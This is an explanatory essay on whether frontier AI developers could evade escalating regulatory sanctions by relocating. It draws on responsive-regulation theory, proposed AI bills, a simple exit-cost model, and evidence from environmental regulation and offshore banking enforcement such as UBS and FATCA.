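# Can AI developers escape enforcement by moving abroad?

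## How escalating sanctions work, and what it means for a firm to leave

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. Most of those outside China, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their management and much of their research staff in the United States, but they use data centres in several countries and sell to customers in most of the world. Governments have begun to regulate them. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, the European Union has its AI Act, and members of the US Congress have introduced several bills.

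Regulators usually plan to talk to a firm first, then fine it, and shut the activity down only as a last resort. This plan assumes that the firm will still be there for the later steps. That assumption is less safe when a developer can move its legal home, people, machines or sales to another jurisdiction, and perhaps even when it only threatens to. How hard it is to leave depends on who is regulating. A developer can leave a US state without leaving the country. It can leave a large foreign market such as the EU without moving its laboratories, though it would lose its customers there. To escape the US federal government, it would have to move nearly everything abroad, and that government can legally stop some of it from going.

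### The enforcement pyramid

The plan is based on a standard theory that the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite call responsive regulation. *Responsive Regulation* (1992) depicts it as a pyramid of sanctions. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then moves up to a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a plant shutdown or temporary suspension of the firm's licence, and, at the peak, permanent loss of the licence. The width of each layer shows its share of enforcement activity, so most of the work happens at the bottom. The sanctions differ by industry. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this set might suit workplace safety, the environment or nursing homes, but would not suit banking.

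Different parts of the pyramid address different reasons for breaking the rules. Braithwaite (2005) explains in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* that some firms want to comply, and for them dialogue is enough. Others comply only when the penalties are high enough that complying costs less, and the middle levels of the pyramid are meant to deter them. When both dialogue and deterrence fail, the most common reason in his view is that the management does not know how to comply. His example is a nuclear power plant manager who lacks the engineering knowledge for the job. A bigger fine will not give the manager that knowledge, so the regulator removes the manager, or withdraws the company's licence if its whole management system is not up to the task. This last resort is called incapacitation, which means taking away a firm's ability to carry on the activity.

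Braithwaite would have the regulator start with dialogue even for serious matters, such as a breach that puts thousands of lives at risk, unless there are compelling reasons to skip it. The regulator moves to a harsher step only when a milder one has failed, and it returns to milder steps when the firm reforms. Easing off matters because a firm that expects no forgiveness gains nothing by giving in. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* connects this approach to game theory. John Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to exploit the other although both do better by cooperating. He found that the regulator's most promising strategy was "tit-for-tat", which means cooperating until the firm cheats, then punishing it, then forgiving it once it cooperates again.

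The pyramid adds intermediate steps to tit-for-tat because some agencies have only one effective power, such as taking a television station off the air. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that such a sanction is politically impossible to use for anything but the most extraordinary offences. The station's owners know this, so they can ignore the agency's demands over lesser offences.

### Why a severe peak should make cooperation cheap

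No agency has the money to punish every breach. One that tries will spread its resources too thinly, and hardened offenders will learn how unlikely serious punishment is. Braithwaite notes that a tax audit can even teach a cheat how much he can get away with. The pyramid deals with this shortage by having firms punish themselves. Near the base, the regulator offers a plan under which the firm might compensate victims and pay for a new compliance system, and makes clear that refusal will lead to something much worse. The firm accepts because the plan costs it less, and the state saves the cost of a prosecution.

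Escalation also discourages stalling. When enforcement is in practice a negotiation, a rational firm will often hold out, because delay postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite take this result from a model by Langbein and Kerwin. They respond that holding out stops being profitable once each refusal brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections.

A second argument for escalating sanctions is that people comply more readily with enforcement they think is fair, according to research Braithwaite cites. An inspector may let a first offence pass but tell the manager that next time she will have to shut down the production line. If the manager agrees, a later shutdown looks fair.

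Braithwaite argues that the height of the pyramid matters because a flat one puts less pressure on firms to settle at the base. In support, Ayres and Braithwaite describe a cluster of agencies, from a study of ninety-six in Australia, that they call "benign big guns". These agencies had great powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks, and the broadcasting tribunal could revoke licences. The study shows that an agency can hold great powers and still regulate gently, but it does not show that the powers produce compliance, because it could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals.

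Later work is less confident about parts of the theory. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini 2013) observes that gradual escalation has proved hard to carry out in many respects. Braithwaite himself, in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (2022), finds little evidence that punishment alone deters corporations, and much stronger evidence for detecting offences and then responding with a mix of measures that includes punishment. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* gives up the big-gun idea as a general theory of social action because violence at the peak tends to backfire, though that has little bearing on withdrawing a licence. The severe sanction at the peak is probably one useful part of a mix, and a regulator that lacks it can probably make up for some of the loss by other means.

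Braithwaite concedes that his theory needs a "big stick" at the top of the pyramid, that big sticks are expensive, and that developing countries mostly have less capacity to wield one. In his 2022 article, he writes that punishment by national justice systems cannot secure accountability on its own when the most culpable companies may be offshore. He calls this an intractable problem for small economies and says it occasionally affects the United States too, citing the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and pollution from ships in international waters. AI developers are less tied to one place than many of the businesses that suited the pyramid, such as coal mines and nursing homes, which could not have moved.

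### Five rungs for a frontier developer

A plausible pyramid for a frontier developer would have five levels: a warning, a published finding, a fine, an order halting a deployment, and loss of permission to train or operate models. Existing law partly provides the lower levels. In the United States the upper levels are only proposals, and the most detailed text is the FRONTIER Act (2026), a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*, 2026).

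Any agency that enforces a law can send a warning letter without any special power. The AI Act also provides for a structured dialogue before the European Commission asks a developer to take measures.

Published findings exist only in a weak form. California's law makes large developers publish their own safety frameworks, which tell the public what they promise to do. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and, within thirty days of receiving the auditor's report, publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, including any material departures from its framework. A large developer here is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

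Existing laws let California seek fines of up to $1 million per violation and let the EU fine companies in proportion to their worldwide turnover. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed bill, would also cap fines at $1 million per violation, but it would count each day as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million. The bill's top tier of developers starts at $5 billion in revenue over three years. A company just above that threshold could lose more than a fifth of its average annual revenue, while the same fine would be a minor expense for the largest technology companies.

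The jurisdictions differ in how they can halt a deployment. Under the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and may fine a provider that refuses. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Each order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, which would give the developer a way back down the pyramid. Escalation would be less orthodox, because the trigger is danger, whatever the developer's past conduct, and the Secretary need not offer a chance to correct the problem first. The Secretary could therefore suspend a cooperative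 developer's model, while an uncooperative developer whose models posed no imminent catastrophic risk would face only fines and court injunctions.

Other proposals for this rung differ on who would decide. A "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Anthropic prefers judges, at least at state level. It told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). That letter came soon after a dispute over a federal draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably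 made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The fifth rung, revoking a licence, does not exist in US or EU law, because neither requires a licence to train a model. The FRONTIER Act's nearest equivalent is a register. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but it would only have to file the statement and pay a fee. The penalty for not having one would be only $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the bill's other main duties. If the theory of the pyramid is right, the lack of a top sanction weakens the lesser ones even before any developer considers moving.

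A state could also lose its sanctions without any developer leaving. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize". Illinois legislators had passed theirs weeks before, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

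### What a developer can move

Exit means moving some or all of a firm out of a regulator's jurisdiction, and AI developers usually move only some. The easiest thing to move is the place of incorporation, which determines whose company law governs the firm and can change without any employee relocating. Moving the headquarters is a larger step, since the management goes too. A developer can also move its staff and their know-how, which includes code, training methods and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model turns input into output. Weights are files and can cross a border quickly, but research teams are slower to move because people have homes and may need visas. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that training and operation require, is slow to build, though a developer can rent capacity in another country. Finally, a developer can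 change its deployment, the set of places where it offers its models, without moving anything physical. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* mentions Apple's delay of its Siri AI in the EU, an example of a company holding back a product from one market while continuing to operate elsewhere.

These moves weaken different sanctions. A developer that has already stopped selling in Europe loses little from an order to stop offering a model there, but leaving that market does not protect it from a ban on training in the country where its researchers and chips are. Changing the place of incorporation may help least. The FRONTIER Act would cover any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, wherever it is incorporated. Its emergency orders would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, along with anyone who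 knowingly helps them evade the order, so a developer could not escape an order by transferring the model to a new company abroad. The orders would also normally cover new models made by modifying the original model's weights.

A law may still cover a developer that moves abroad, but the government may not be able to enforce it. Legal reach, the range of people and conduct that a law claims to cover, differs from enforcement power, the practical ability to make a firm pay or obey. A developing country's tax law, for example, may cover both the land a multinational owns there and the profits it earns there. Braithwaite observes that officials in such a country might do quite well at taxing the land, which cannot move, but may lack the trained staff to pursue profits that the company has shifted abroad. Distance alone does not determine enforcement power, though. Australia, with better-staffed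 tax authorities, could recover about a billion dollars in avoided tax for every million it spent on pursuing profit shifting. Similarly, to enforce an order that names a developer's foreign affiliate, a government still needs some hold over the people who run the affiliate's servers, or over something they depend on.

Threatening to leave is a separate tactic from leaving. A firm that leaves moves something beyond the regulator's reach but gives up whatever it leaves behind, and it will presumably weigh that loss against the sanction it avoids. A threat is easy to make and only has to be believed. It can work while legislators are still drafting the law, before there is any sanction to avoid. It is most likely to affect the severest sanctions. A government that expects to lose jobs and tax revenue may come to see a halt order as unusable, in the way that a broadcasting regulator cannot bring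 itself to take a station off the air. A developer that senses this has less reason to settle while the regulator is still using its mildest measures.

In that sense, the threat to leave is the firm's own big stick. Braithwaite does not regard this as bad in itself. He describes companies that answer excessive union demands with litigation or political pressure, and argues that when both sides can credibly escalate, both have a reason to negotiate. A threat to leave might likewise restrain a regulator that asks too much. The problem for enforcement arises when only the firm's threat is credible.

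An agency that threatens sanctions may be bluffing, and so may a firm that threatens to leave. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, who worked to maintain the belief that compliance was inevitable even though courts imposed only trivial fines. They add that such an agency is vulnerable to a litigious firm determined to expose the bluff. A developer that announces its departure and then stays similarly risks having officials discount its next announcement.

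## When the option to leave weakens a sanction

A sanction's effect on a firm that is free to leave depends on what leaving would cost. In a simple model, a firm facing a new rule has three options. It can comply, at a cost of c. It can stay and break the rule, at an expected cost of p × s, where p is the probability that the regulator catches and sanctions it and s is the cost of the sanction. Or it can leave, at an exit cost of x, which is the sum of its moving expenses, the value of the customers and inputs it leaves behind, and any penalties that still reach it. The firm chooses the cheapest option.

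The firm therefore complies only if the cost of compliance (c) is lower than both the expected penalty (p × s) and the cost of leaving (x). Once the expected penalty is higher than the cost of leaving, raising the penalty further adds no deterrence, because the firm can avoid it by leaving.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs $2 billion and the highest expected penalty is $10 billion. A firm with an exit cost of $1 billion would leave, while one with an exit cost of $40 billion would comply. The table shows what each firm would do as the regulator escalates.

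| Expected penalty for staying and violating | Firm with exit cost of $1 billion | Firm with exit cost of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Stays and violates | Stays and violates |
| $1.5 billion | Leaves | Stays and violates |
| $10 billion | Leaves | Complies |
| $100 billion | Leaves | Complies |

The mobile firm does not comply at any level of penalty. Raising the penalty only makes it leave instead of staying and violating the rules. To make it comply, the regulator would have to bring the cost of complying below $1 billion or push the exit cost above $2 billion. It could raise the exit cost by keeping some power to penalize the firm after it leaves. If a fifth of the $10 billion expected penalty could still reach the firm abroad, its exit cost would rise to $3 billion and it would comply.

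The option to leave does little to weaken small sanctions. Almost any move would cost a frontier developer more than California's maximum fine for a violation, so its realistic options there are to comply or pay. Leaving becomes relevant when the sanction is severe, such as a fine that takes a large share of revenue or an order that stops the business. Exclusion from a market is a special case because the firm loses roughly what it would give up by withdrawing.

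### Bluffing

Officials who fear losing jobs and tax revenue usually cannot tell whether leaving would cost a firm $1 billion or $40 billion. The firm's managers know more, and they have a reason to make leaving sound cheap.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the regulator values ending a harm at $4 billion and would lose $6 billion in jobs and tax if the firm left. Suppose too that the firm would comply if it stayed, and that the harm would continue from abroad if it left. If q is the probability of departure, escalating has an expected gain of $4 billion × (1 − q) and an expected loss of $6 billion × q, so it is worthwhile only when q is below 40%. The firm with the $40 billion exit cost would never leave, but if its executives convince officials that the probability of departure is above 40%, the officials will stop at a mild sanction. If the expected penalty at that level is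 $0.5 billion, the firm will accept it and keep violating, because complying would cost $2 billion.

European climate policy gives some idea of how far firms' threats to leave can differ from what they expect to do. The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Industrial firms at first received most of their permits free. The European Commission planned to auction them from 2013, but carbon-intensive industries objected strongly, and in 2009 it decided to keep free permits for industries it considered likely to move their emissions abroad. Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013), in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, point out that the Commission did not know firms' true compliance costs and that firms had an incentive to exaggerate them.

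In 2009, the researchers interviewed managers of 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries by telephone, asking whether carbon pricing would force the firm to outsource production or close the site. They scored the answers from 1 (no harmful effect) to 5 (complete closure), with 3 meaning a loss of at least a tenth of production or jobs. The average score was 1.87, and no industry's average firm expected to close down and relocate. Yet the industries exempt from auctions produced about 85% of the sampled manufacturers' emissions. The researchers estimated that governments could have raised about €3 billion more a year by withdrawing the exemption from industries that traded heavily but emitted little carbon.

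These scores record what managers expected, which may differ from what their firms later did. But the managers had more reason to overstate the danger than to understate it, and they did not know that the interviewers were scoring them, so the low average is fairly convincing.

Concessions to firms that would have stayed anyway are common elsewhere too. *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development* (Bartik, 2018) reviewed 34 estimates, from 30 studies, of how often business incentives change a firm's decision about where to locate, expand or remain. Typical incentives probably change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them, and the rest would have made a similar decision anyway. Bartik thinks many of the studies overestimate the effect.

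Officials still shouldn't treat every threat as a bluff, because some of the firms in these studies did respond to the money. Martin and colleagues argue that compensation should go where it most reduces the expected damage from relocation, which is not necessarily to the firms most likely to leave. A firm should get nothing if it will leave whatever the government offers, or if it will stay without compensation. By the same reasoning, easing a sanction for a developer with a very high exit cost gives up compliance without saving any jobs.

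### Where the harm falls

The regulator's calculation changes if the firm's departure would also remove the harm from the country. Suppose a chatbot gives people dangerous medical advice, and its developer responds to a threatened fine by withdrawing it from the country. The developer has in effect imposed incapacitation on itself. The country loses a service that some people valued, along with any jobs attached to it, but the advice stops. In the invented example, the regulator would now gain its $4 billion whether the firm complied or left, so escalation would be worthwhile as long as the chance of departure was below two thirds, and a bluffing firm would have to be more convincing to deter it.

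Withdrawal does not prevent harm that crosses borders. A factory that moves abroad still warms the climate with its greenhouse gases, but the country it left loses the jobs and can no longer regulate the emissions. Frontier AI laws partly address dangers of this kind. Criminals could use a model to attack computer networks in a country where the developer has no staff, data centres or customers. A government that drove the developer away would still face that risk, and would have less influence over the people able to reduce it.

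A firm can produce the same result without leaving. In 2013 California began requiring large industrial emitters to hold permits for their greenhouse gases. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) tracked 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed US companies from 2010 to 2015, and compared those inside and outside California before and after the rule. Companies that found it hard to raise outside finance cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants elsewhere. But their plants in other states increased emissions by 29% relative to plants whose owners had no Californian operations. These companies' total emissions rose by as much as 21%. Companies with easier access to finance did not shift their emissions or reduce their total.

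The constrained companies mostly moved production to similar plants they already owned and were not fully using, so they didn't have to pay to build new ones. In the model's terms, their exit cost for that part of the business was low, even though their refineries and factories could not move. A developer with spare capacity in several places could shift a training run similarly.

Governments also have more reason to be lenient when harm crosses borders. According to IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, politicians are especially likely to weaken environmental rules to attract plants when the damage is widely dispersed, or when they can shift it to a neighbour by putting plants near the border. When the damage stays local, they may instead compete to keep plants out. A jurisdiction that hosts a frontier AI developer is closer to the case of dispersed damage,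 because it receives the jobs and much of the tax while people everywhere share the risk of a catastrophe.

### A three-step game

So far the exit cost has been a fixed number, but governments can change it. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes the contest between a government and technology companies as a three-step game.

The government moves first and decides whether to regulate. If it does, it normally begins with conduct inside its own borders, because it has agencies and police there and can detect violations more cheaply. The companies then choose whether to comply, evade or withdraw. Evasion has a specific meaning here: a company moves an activity to a place with lighter rules but still hopes to supply customers in the country it left. A company that withdraws gives up those customers. In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or fights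 it, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. The players can go through these steps several times before they settle into one of four outcomes:

- The government does not regulate, because it thinks the harm is small or that policing evasion would cost more than it is worth.
- Companies comply, because evasion is too expensive or because they expect the government to defeat it.
- Some companies comply and others evade, and the government accepts that it cannot stop all the evasion.
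- Companies withdraw from the market, because both complying and evading cost too much.

A firm's exit cost can be much higher if it has to withdraw from a country's market than if it can evade the law from abroad. The two firms in the worked example could be the same developer. Suppose moving its operations costs $1 billion and its customers in the country are worth $39 billion. It leaves if it can still serve them from abroad, because its exit cost is then only $1 billion, but it complies if leaving means losing them, because its exit cost is then $40 billion. The government raises the exit cost from $1 billion to $40 billion by extending its law to foreign suppliers and enforcing it.

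Lancieri and colleagues argue that evasion is much easier for digital services than for physical goods. A government can seize a factory or stop bulky goods such as cars at the port. But a company can supply a digital service from abroad, and governments find it difficult to block websites. Online gambling companies, for example, have long served customers in places where gambling is illegal.

For Google Books, Google moved only the step that the law covered. It scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then made the service available in Europe. European copyright law did not cover the scanning because it applies only to acts within its own territory. Something similar could happen with AI. The EU's AI Act covers providers outside the EU whose systems affect its market, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to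 have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. But it is unsettled whether that copyright law covers training done elsewhere, which gives developers an incentive to train outside the EU.

Governments have closed such gaps before. American and European competition authorities once pursued only cartels formed on their own territory, but they now prosecute those that raise domestic prices, wherever they were formed. In 2018 the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. The act requires US-based companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena, wherever they store it. The US could easily enforce such a law against Microsoft because the company's headquarters and management were in the United States. Wider legal reach makes leaving less attractive to a firm only if the government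 can enforce the law after the firm has left.

The article concludes that evasion "seems to be a relatively rare scenario", even though moving digital services costs little. It attributes this partly to companies knowing that governments can make evasion more expensive in the third step. The article supports this judgement with examples but doesn't count how often companies evade. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold instead write that "often" some companies comply while others evade. Both statements could be true if most rules have a few evaders but most companies don't evade.

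Governments also may not always take the third step. Most laws don't apply abroad, partly because overlapping national rules make products worse or more expensive, and because other countries may retaliate. A company that moves can also give its new host country a reason to keep its rules light by bringing jobs and exports.

### Do environmental rules drive plants abroad?

Economists have studied a similar question for decades. Under the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules push dirty industries into countries with lax ones. The hypothesis is hard to test. Saleem and Gozgor (2026), in *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated*, note that governments often tighten rules because pollution has risen, so simply comparing rules and trade can be misleading. Broad trade figures can also hide large differences between industries. When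 they tested trade between South Asia and richer countries with industry-level data, the apparent shift of dirty industry to South Asia became weaker and less reliable.

Hanna (2006), in *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, avoided much of this problem by using the US Clean Air Act. Each year the federal government classifies every county by whether it meets national air quality standards, and polluting plants in counties that fail face much stricter rules than similar plants elsewhere. Hanna linked these classifications to confidential data on 2,235 US multinationals from 1966 to 1999 to test whether a company expanded abroad when more of its American plants came under the strict rules. Because she compared companies in the same industry, and the same company over time, an oil shock or recession that affected a whole industry would not distort the result.

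The strict rules led the average regulated company to increase its foreign assets in the affected industry by 5.3% and its foreign output by about 9%. Across all the multinationals, the extra foreign assets amounted to about 0.6% of their domestic assets in polluting industries. Companies did not become more likely to start investing abroad, or to invest in more countries. Large companies accounted for most of the effect, and the evidence suggests they mainly expanded existing operations. They did not favour poorer countries, where environmental rules were usually weaker.

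To count as evasion in Lancieri and colleagues' sense, these companies would also have to supply American customers from abroad. Hanna's estimates for sales back to the United States were positive but too imprecise to show whether this happened. She also regards her figures as a lower bound for the effect of a uniform national rule, because some companies would have moved production to a less regulated American county instead of abroad.

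Research within the United States suggests that this domestic movement was large. IZA World of Labor describes a study which found that counties failing the ozone standard attracted 26% to 45% fewer new plants in the affected industries. Existing plants in those counties survived longer, partly because the strictest requirements applied to new ones. The figures for new plants and foreign assets measure different things and cannot be compared directly, but they are consistent with the idea that a rule covering one county or US state is easier to avoid than a national one.

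*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reports more mixed results. It reviews 64 studies, after excluding 15 with a serious risk of bias. Some of the 64 use economic models to predict leakage, the share of a scheme's emission cuts that is offset by higher emissions elsewhere. Their predictions average about 27% but range from −8% to 90%. A negative figure means that emissions elsewhere fall too, for example because cleaner technology spreads.

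Studies of what happened find less movement, except in investment and in electricity trade between US states. Under permit schemes in California and a group of eastern states, some power generation shifted to unregulated neighbouring states, roughly as the models had predicted. The review combined the studies' estimates and found no statistically significant effect on international trade (0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.09) or on companies moving emissions between their own sites (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). Some companies can still move emissions when the average effect is not significant, as Bartram and colleagues found in California. The review did find a significant shift of investment away from the regulated areas. Studies of China's pilot schemes detected this within a few years, although permits there cost only about $5 a tonne.

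Free permits may partly explain the lack of an effect on international trade. Most of the studies that looked for an effect cover the early years of the EU system, when these permits protected vulnerable industries from much of the cost. Chen and colleagues also suspect that leakage may be worse under regional schemes than national ones, though they consider the evidence unclear.

Overall, the environmental research suggests that firms rarely move existing operations abroad in response to a rule. The evidence that they also expand at home is weaker.

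### How far heavy industry resembles AI

A frontier developer's data centres are tied to a site and its power supply, but its model weights, code and online services are much easier to move. Saleem and Gozgor note that economists regard technology and finance companies as "footloose", meaning cheap to relocate, while cement and steel are tied to infrastructure and local demand. Studies of European companies reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that investment moved more in industries that were footloose or needed less capital. The environmental evidence therefore probably understates how easily a developer could move its software and staff. Token sales, in which start-ups raise money by selling digital coins, are more mobile, and researchers have traced some of them moving to Europe.

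The size of the burden also differs. Environmental compliance is usually only a small fraction of a firm's total costs, so c is low in the model and most firms would comply even if leaving were fairly cheap. An AI safety rule that requires a published framework and an annual audit may be similar. But an order to stop training or deploying a company's best model could cost the developer much of its future revenue, and evidence that factories tolerate modest costs doesn't show that a developer would accept a loss that large.

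The number of regulated companies also matters. A 5% increase in foreign assets, averaged over more than two thousand multinationals, is a small loss for a clean-air policy. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so if one left, it could take a large part of the regulated activity with it. Leakage can also happen without a move, since foreign rivals can grow while a regulated company stays where it is.

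The finding about new investment may be the one that applies best to AI. Frontier developers are still adding computing capacity quickly, so they have many more decisions ahead about where to build than a mature industry does. A government could lose most future data centres to other countries even if all its existing ones stayed.

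## Offshore finance: moving the books while the business stays

Money is easier to move than a cement works or a data centre, and its owner can often move it on paper while everything else stays in place, so offshore finance is a harder test for enforcement than heavy industry. Swiss banking secrecy survived decades of foreign criticism, but since 2008 governments have uncovered much of the private wealth hidden abroad, and the United States has nearly ended one kind of corporate move. Governments have had less success with the profits of multinational companies.

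### Moving money on paper

A wealthy person can hide savings by putting them in a shell company, which exists only to own things. The bank account is then in the company's name instead of the owner's. Banks also use booking centres, where an account is legally recorded even though the client and adviser may be elsewhere. For example, someone in Florida can own American shares through a Panamanian company with an account booked in Zurich.

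Companies shift profits in a similar way. The US Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) describes two common methods. One is to set an artificial price for a sale between two parts of the same group. In a made-up example, a company sells software rights worth $100 million to its subsidiary in a tax haven for $20 million. The other $80 million of profit then appears in the haven. If the tax rate is 20% at home and 5% in the haven, the company saves $12 million. In the second method, the subsidiary in the haven lends money to the company at home, which deducts the interest from its taxable profit.

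In a corporate inversion, a US company merges with a foreign one so that the combined group has a foreign parent for tax purposes, although the US company's shareholders still own more than half of the group. Before a tax reform in December 2017, the United States taxed American parents on their worldwide income but foreign parents generally only on their US earnings, so an inversion removed US tax on foreign profits. Marples and Gravelle (2021), in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, note that early companies to invert typically kept their headquarters in the United States and did not systematically move jobs or capital abroad.

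The CBO looked at companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014 and were profitable in both the year before and the year after. On average, their worldwide tax fell from 29% of earnings to 18%. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and individual results varied widely, but it suggests that a change on paper could save a company a lot of tax.

Households keep about 7% of their net financial wealth in foreign financial centres, a share that barely changed between 2001 and 2023, according to *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026). Owning such assets is legal if the owner declares the income. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that owners failed to declare more than 90% of this wealth before the reforms of the past fifteen years. Companies booked about $1 trillion of profits in tax havens in 2022, according to Tax Journal's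 *New report proposes billionaire tax*.

### UBS and the threat of indictment

In early 2008 the Swiss finance minister said that banking secrecy would be "a nut too hard to crack". About a year later, Switzerland's largest bank, UBS, began giving its clients' names to the US government.

In 2000, UBS agreed to report American clients who held US securities to the US tax agency, the IRS. According to the charges described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, its bankers then helped clients open new accounts in the names of sham companies or other people, and moved the assets there. The bankers also travelled to the United States about 3,800 times in 2004 alone to discuss clients' accounts. The accounts were legally Swiss, but the bank did much of its selling in the United States.

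In February 2009 UBS admitted helping clients hide accounts from the IRS. It agreed to pay $780 million, stop serving Americans with undeclared accounts and identify some of its clients. Prosecutors would drop their charge against the bank if it complied.

Swiss law still restricted disclosure. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, ordered UBS to hand over data on 255 clients, and some of them sued. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court (2011) decided the case in *Disclosure of UBS customer data by FINMA to the US Department of Justice ruled lawful*. The court agreed with the clients that the banking statute did not allow FINMA to lift their secrecy, but it upheld the order under a general power to avert serious and imminent danger. It held that FINMA had good reason to expect that the United States would otherwise indict UBS, that the indictment would bankrupt the bank, and that its collapse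 would severely damage the Swiss economy.

Emmenegger (2017), in *Swiss banking secrecy and the problem of international cooperation in tax matters*, attributes the outcome to two dependencies: Swiss banks needed access to the US financial market, and Switzerland needed its largest banks. American prosecutors could therefore put pressure on the Swiss government by threatening one of those banks. Dollar payments are an important part of access to the US market, because most international ones pass through banks in the United States. A Swiss bank can move its accounts to another booking centre, but it cannot easily replace the dollar. An AI developer may depend on the supply of advanced chips in a comparable way.

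The threat was as drastic as Ayres and Braithwaite's example of taking a television station off the air, yet Swiss officials believed it. This may be partly because most of the damage would have fallen on Switzerland, though a large bank failure during a financial crisis would have hurt Americans too. A government that closes a company at home bears more of the loss itself. California would bear more of it if it closed a developer based in San Francisco, and so would the US federal government, to a lesser extent.

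PBS (2009) reported that after the first 255 names, UBS agreed in August 2009 to hand over details of another 4,450 accounts, and that the IRS expected thousands more Americans to come forward under an amnesty.

The Justice Department then offered most other Swiss banks a way to settle. According to the department's *Justice Department Reaches Final Resolutions Under Swiss Bank Program*, a bank that suspected it had committed tax offences could avoid prosecution if it came forward by the end of 2013, disclosed its cross-border business, paid a penalty and cooperated in later cases. Banks already under criminal investigation could not join. Eighty banks signed agreements between March 2015 and January 2016 and paid more than $1.36 billion.

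This resembles the bargain Braithwaite recommends near the base of the pyramid. The programme also made it harder for clients to escape by switching banks. Each bank had to identify the other banks that had sent money to its hidden accounts or received money when those accounts closed. A client who moved savings from one Swiss bank to another could therefore leave a trail that led prosecutors to the second bank.

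### FATCA and automatic exchange

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), in force since 2014, turned pressure on individual banks into a general rule. It requires foreign banks and other financial institutions to report their American clients to the IRS. If a bank refuses, anyone in the United States who pays it certain kinds of income, such as dividends and interest, must withhold 30% of the payment.

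Suppose a foreign bank receives $200 million a year in such payments and earns $5 million from American clients who want secrecy. Refusing to report those clients would cost it $60 million. These figures are invented, but most international banks face a similar choice, because their other clients can't easily do without American securities. The payer is within American jurisdiction, so the United States can collect the penalty without a foreign court. By 2022, FATCA agreements with the United States covered 113 countries.

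Other governments wanted the same information. Before 2014, a tax office generally had to ask a foreign government about a particular person and give grounds for suspicion. The G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) then developed the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) on the model of FATCA. Under the CRS, banks report the balances and financial income of foreign residents every year to their own country's tax authority, which passes the data to the clients' countries of residence. By 2022 the reports covered about €12.6 trillion. The CRS has no equivalent of FATCA's withholding. Countries join partly because they receive information in return and partly because staying out can damage their reputation.

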